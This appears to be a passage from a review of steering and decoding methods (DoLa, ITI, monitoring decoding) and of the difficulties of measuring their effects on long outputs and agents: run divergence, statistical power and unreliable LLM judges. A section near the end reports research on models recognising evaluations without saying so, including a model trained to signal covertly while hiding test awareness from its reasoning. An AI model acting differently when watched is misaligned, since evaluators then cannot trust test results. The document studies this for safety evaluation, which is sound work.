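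One explanation is that errors build up because the model continues from its own mistakes. To test this, Zhao and colleagues put a false detail, such as a wrong date of birth, in the first sentence and had the model write the rest. The second sentence was only half a point less accurate than after a true opening. Across all the text after the first sentence, precision was slightly higher with the false opening (91.2%) than with the true one (90.8%). In ordinary biographies, a false claim made the next claim slightly more likely to be false (a correlation of about 0.1), but the correlation disappeared for claims further on.

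The other explanation is that the model runs out of facts it recalls reliably and moves on to ones it recalls less reliably. One experiment compared 400 words on one part of a person's life with 400 words split between two parts, balancing the topics so that both conditions covered the same material. Splitting the words between two topics raised precision by 2.3 to 2.9 points. Lengthening an earlier section on a different topic hardly changed the accuracy of the next one, so a long context wasn't the main cause either.

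For biographies, running out of facts is the better explanation. But biographies are a weak test of whether errors spread, because a wrong birthday has little bearing on the facts of someone's career. The study also covers only one model and answers of at most about 500 words. In reasoning, later steps depend directly on earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a model using DoLa began a maths problem by miscounting the toys needed for a dog shelter, which made each later total wrong.

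If errors build up, a method that works token by token could prevent many later errors by correcting one early token. *Monitoring Decoding* (Chang, Cao and Lin, 2025) relies on this idea. Its method compares each short run of tokens with the predictions of a more knowledgeable model, gives early tokens the most weight, and searches for replacements when the two models disagree. The paper reports gains of 11 to 15 points for Llama 2 7B Chat on TruthfulQA, trivia and maths, which all have fairly short answers.

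If the model has used all the relevant facts it knows, neither these methods nor steering can supply more, a limit that Ryu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both acknowledge. In that case, the best outcome is that the model leaves out further claims. Monitoring decoding uses a more knowledgeable second model, which could add facts, but the improvement would then come partly from that model.

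Integrative decoding, however, added true claims without a second model, so a single greedy answer evidently leaves out some facts the model can produce. Sampling many answers may recover some of those facts, but DoLa and ITI don't use this approach.

Even with the facts in the prompt, a decoding method may improve long answers only slightly. *SFAD* (2026) includes tests of context-aware decoding, which favours tokens that become more likely when the source text is present. On Llama 3.1 8B, context-aware decoding raised factual consistency by 11 and 23 points on two summary tests, but raised faithfulness by only 0.5 to 2.2 points on three sets of long answers. The two kinds of task used different scores, so it is uncertain how much smaller the gain on long answers is.

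### Package names and tool calls

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether DoLa or its successors make an agent's tool calls or final reports more accurate. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes their use in reducing invented content in text and image descriptions. RealControlBench ran ITI on tool-use conversations, but not to improve factual accuracy.

The nearest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who asked models which packages to install for a programming task and looked the names up in the official indexes. DoLa reduced invented names compared with greedy decoding, and ActLCD reduced them further, by up to 9 points. An agent might run the install command itself, so an invented package name does more harm than an invented name in an essay. But the test only checks what the model recommends, and a package that exists can still be the wrong one.

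DoLa may also make agents less reliable. It lowered accuracy on multi-step maths problems by 0.9 to 4.2 points in four of the five models that Zhang and colleagues tested. Its repetition penalty could also do harm, because an agent often has to repeat a file path or an account number exactly. DoLa's cutoff should protect brackets and other tokens that have nearly all the probability, because it excludes unlikely alternatives. The arguments of a tool call are less protected, since their tokens often have lower probability, and one changed character can make the call fail.

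## Why effects in long and agentic outputs are hard to measure

A researcher can give the steered and unsteered models the same two-option question and compare two numbers. In a long output, the models no longer share the same context once steering changes a token, because each continues from its own text. By the tenth step of a coding task, the two agents may be editing different files, and any difference in their results may come from the files as much as from the steering.

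### Runs that drift apart

Runs of the same agent on the same task can differ even without steering. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models as coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with two agent programs and two sampling settings, and ran each combination ten times. Runs with identical settings often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to solve the task in different ways. This happened even at temperature 0, where a model should always pick the most probable token, because the software that runs the models introduces small variations. Comparing one steered run with one unsteered run therefore mixes the effect of steering with differences that would also appear between two unsteered runs.

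Researchers can compare methods on the same inputs by replaying a fixed history and looking only at the next decision. Cai and colleagues do this in the safety part of RealControlBench. The model reads a task, an agent's earlier steps and one proposed command, then labels the command safe or unsafe. Nobody runs the commands, so every method judges the same ones. But in the benchmark's multi-turn conversations, the agents run freely.

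Replay isolates the direct effect of steering on one decision and takes little compute. But the replayed history contains none of the steered agent's own mistakes, and that agent might never have reached the replayed situation. Free runs include the effects of steering on earlier steps, but they don't show which step changed the outcome. A researcher could combine the two methods by replaying a run up to a chosen step, then letting several steered and several unsteered copies continue from there.

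Replay still requires careful scoring. With every method tested, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B labelled all commands from harmful tasks unsafe, including harmless steps such as listing files. Steering still raised Qwen's overall accuracy from 37% to as much as 48%, but the whole gain came from commands in ordinary tasks.

### Outputs that go missing

Strong steering can stop a reply from ever ending, and researchers then have to decide how to count it. *How Far Can You Steer?* dropped every triplet with an unfinished reply, including seven of the 96 for refusal. In the remaining 89, the average refusal score was 2.25 out of 4 with steering away from refusal and 2.62 without steering. If the seven were restored, the steered average would be at most 2.38, even if every missing reply had scored 4, and the unsteered average would be at least 2.43. Steering therefore lowered refusal even under the least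 favourable assumption. But the averages would still not show that seven replies were unusable, because the scale has no score for that.

Keeping such replies causes the opposite problem. *Sweep Less, Steer More* warns that a judge may score nonsense as hallucination, which makes a failed intervention look successful. *Genesis Steering* (2026) therefore gives degenerate text its own category. It tests each prompt at a range of steering strengths and reports the share of prompts on which steering switches the model between refusing and complying while the text stays intact. If the text degenerates first, the prompt counts as a failure and stays in the total. However, this measure chooses the best strength for each prompt after seeing the results, which a deployed system couldn't do.

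For agents, the equivalent is to count timeouts, crashes and invalid calls as failures. Error rates among completed calls have a similar bias, because steering that suppresses calls changes which requests the error rate covers.

### Success rates near zero

A whole-task score can hide a real improvement when the agent fails nearly every task. Suppose a conversation succeeds only if the agent gets five things right, each with an independent 30% chance. It succeeds 0.24% of the time. If steering doubles the chance of one of the five, such as asking for a missing detail, success rises to 0.49%. In 600 conversations, that means about three successes instead of one or two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

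Gemma 2 9B came close to this situation in RealControlBench, where it almost never completed a conversation with or without steering. The benchmark's scoring program separately records whether the agent's calls had the right outcome and whether it asked or declined at the right moment, but the main results combine the two. Publishing them separately would make the test more informative without any extra scoring.

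*OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, measures progress towards tens of subgoals at every step. Partial scores should be reported with a final success rate, because an agent can make progress on many subgoals without finishing the task.

### Whether a two-point gain is real

Take the best steering result on Qwen3-8B in RealControlBench, a rise from 50 to 63 of the 600 conversations (8.33% to 10.50%). If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is

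√[ (0.0833 × 0.9167 + 0.105 × 0.895) / 600 ] ≈ 0.017

or about 1.7 percentage points. The gain of 2.17 points is therefore about 1.3 standard errors. If steering did nothing, a difference at least this large in either direction would appear about 20% of the time. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 5.5.

This calculation is biased in favour of steering, because the method was the best of five, and the best of several noisy results tends to be a lucky one. Four of the five beat the unsteered agent, but they shared a baseline, so one unlucky baseline run would make them all look good.

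Choosing the settings can add a similar bias. In the instruction-following tests, Cai and colleagues chose the best layer and strength on the same 200 questions they used to report results. Most methods had 15 settings to choose from. If all 15 had a true success rate of 30% and independent errors, the highest score would still average almost 36%. Prompting scored about 90% or more, so this bias can't explain its lead. But a bias of almost 6 points would be larger than any of the gains on whole conversations.

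In another respect, the calculation is too strict because it ignores that both versions of the agent faced the same 600 conversations. A paired analysis sets aside the conversations that both solved or both failed. The difference is always 13, but its standard error depends on how many conversations only one version solved. All the rows below are compatible with the published totals.

| Solved only with steering | Solved only without steering | Gain in standard errors |
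|---|---|---|
| 58 | 45 | 1.3 |
| 33 | 20 | 1.8 |
| 19 | 6 | 2.6 |

The last row would be fairly strong evidence, but it requires an agent that gets much the same result each time it tries a task. One of the coding agents in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time, so its results were mixed on about 37% of tasks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes reporting the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation that comes from differences between questions rather than between repeated trials. A paired analysis helps more when this share is higher.

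An unpaired test would need about 2,850 conversations per version, or nearly five runs through the 600, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2.17-point gain at the 5% significance level. For a one-point gain, it would need about 12,600 conversations per version, or 21 runs.

Repeating the same tasks can take fewer runs than these figures suggest. For the coding agent above, the standard deviation of scores between runs was 1.5 points on repeated tasks, compared with 2.1 if each run had drawn 500 new tasks. The variance is about half as large, so about half as many runs would be enough, but they would show only whether steering helps on those particular tasks.

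Coding benchmarks have the same problem. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points across the 12 combinations of model, program and sampling setting. The seven-point gain that Luan and colleagues reported for the cap on overthinking and overacting would be only one standard error if they used 100 tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that even a significant difference between two single runs doesn't establish that the methods differ. Something that affected every task in one run, such as a change in server software, could also cause the difference.

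### Judges of long transcripts

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges with human experts on research reports, surveys, stories and other texts averaging 9,250 tokens. Most earlier tests of judges used texts of a few hundred tokens. Across 32 combinations of judge and instructions, the average accuracy at picking the better of two texts was 0.56 and the best was 0.67, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

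An inaccurate judge can make a large effect look small. Suppose the steered report is more honest than the unsteered one in 80% of pairs. A judge with 67% accuracy and random errors would pick the steered report in only 60% of pairs, and a judge with 56% accuracy would pick it in 54%.

Accuracy fell with length on only three of the six datasets, so length wasn't the only cause. Judges also gave higher scores to outputs that looked thorough. One report of about 12,000 tokens spent only a few sentences on the user's main question, but the judge gave it 9.26 and the human gave it 5.87. GPT-5.2 gave contradictory verdicts on 56% of pairs of medical reviews when the researchers swapped the order of the two texts. Some judges returned no score when the material exceeded their input limit. Chen and colleagues counted these cases as errors, but a study that dropped them would lose many of its longest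 outputs.

An agent's mistake may not show in its final reply. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated a customer-support desk and created 300 faulty runs, each made by inserting one fault into a correct run, such as paying a refund without checking eligibility. Four of the six kinds of fault left the final reply unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter judge given only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the kind, but it flagged the correct versions just as often, so it could not tell the two apart.

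When Mohammadi gave the same model the full record and told it to check each step, the model flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs. It still missed most of the promises that Mohammadi had added to replies. The original runs had only six steps, so this doesn't show that the model could check hundreds of steps.

A steering study needs the same control. A judge that flags 40% of steered runs has shown little until the researcher knows how many unsteered runs it flags. If the judge catches a share c of bad runs and wrongly flags a share w of good ones, then

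true share of bad runs = (share flagged − w) / (c − w)

With c at 60% and w at 10%, a fall in flagged runs from 20% to 15% corresponds to a real fall from 20% to 10%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for transaction agents, traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. The correction assumes that the judge errs at the same rates on steered and unsteered runs, which may not hold if steering makes the text repetitive or strange.

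Judges can do much better on narrow questions. In *ProMemAgent* (2026), which tests assistants on long-running tasks, GPT-5-mini agreed with two human annotators about 95% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 94% of the time. *WorldBench* (2026) used judges only to check emails and notes. Three judges agreed on 94% of items and ranked the agents in the same order as people did, but all three were slightly too lenient. By contrast, Sun's three judges disagreed about whether self-critique had made answers better or worse.

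RealControlBench partly follows this approach. Programs check the tool calls, and a judge model assesses only whether the agent asked or declined properly. But the judge, Qwen3-8B, is also one of the models under test, so checking its ratings against human ratings would be especially useful.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently if it recognises that researchers are testing it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites UK AI Security Institute tests of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without prompting in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Researchers therefore can't assume that a model takes a scenario as real just because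 its reasoning doesn't mention a test.

Whether a model recognises a test also depends on the format. Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning included remarks that it was answering a test question on 43% of TruthfulQA items, but on only 2% of tasks from AgentHarm, a set of harmful requests to agents. This difference could explain part of the gap between short-answer and agent results. Steering could also change whether the model recognises a test. Steering test awareness altered safety-relevant behaviour in some earlier experiments, but in others, adding or removing remarks about testing in a model's reasoning had only small effects.

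Donnelly and colleagues tried to detect from activations when a model recognises a test without saying so. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to print a section sign in its answer when it recognised a test and to leave the subject of testing out of its reasoning. Probes and two other kinds of internal readout didn't reliably predict when the sign would appear, so researchers can't yet use them to set aside the runs in which a model recognised the test.

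### Which models outsiders can steer

Steering requires access to a model's activations, which outsiders have only when the developer releases the weights. Developers can steer their own closed models, but outsiders can't repeat those experiments. Most of the steered models in these studies have 7 to 70 billion parameters.

This restriction worsens the problem of low success rates, because both benefits and damage would be easier to detect in a more capable agent. Results from small models may also not hold for large ones, as the difference between the two Llama 2 models on hallucination suggests.

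### What better evidence would cost

Pres and colleagues set four criteria, including a realistic setting and a comparison with the unsteered model. Meeting them needn't take much compute. Their own test, with two prewritten replies to each of 50 prompts, takes only 200 passes through the model.

An agent version could replace the replies with a safe and an unsafe tool call after a stored history. It would detect a rise in the probability of the unsafe call even if that call never occurred in a few hundred runs. But the setting would be only partly realistic, because the agent wouldn't encounter the results of its own actions.

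The last column below extends to agents the scheme in which Gao and colleagues match each kind of claim to the evidence it needs.

| Claim | Evidence Gao and colleagues ask for | Equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Steering moves the target score | Comparison with matched random vectors | Runs with random vectors, which can also stop tool calls |
| The effect follows the meaning of the answers | Reassigned labels, plus tests of row, position and part of the vector | Renamed and reordered tools |
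| The effect is selective | Matched situations that need different responses | Tasks in which the same call is right in one case and wrong in the other |
| Steering controls generated text | Free replies, scored separately from the option test | Complete runs, scored on actions and results |

Renaming tools takes little work because researchers can do it in stored conversations. Tests of selectivity take more, since someone has to write pairs of tasks that differ only in whether a tool call is acceptable.

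Complete runs use the most compute. Comparing steering with no steering, prompting and one random vector would take 10,000 runs, with five runs per condition on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The runs by Bjarnason and colleagues used an average of about 426,000 tokens, so the comparison would need roughly 4.3 billion. Their university group used six times that many, so the comparison is feasible for a single steering setting. Testing 15 settings this way would take 37,500 steered runs, not counting runs for the other three conditions.

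Choosing the setting with replays, freezing it, and then doing complete runs only on new tasks would take less compute. The complete runs are still needed because a setting that passes selection can fail on new tasks. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, 55 settings stayed within a limit of three percentage points of lost capability during selection, but only 44 did so again on new questions. Only 40 both stayed within the limit and kept a clear effect on behaviour, even though the new questions were still multiple-choice.
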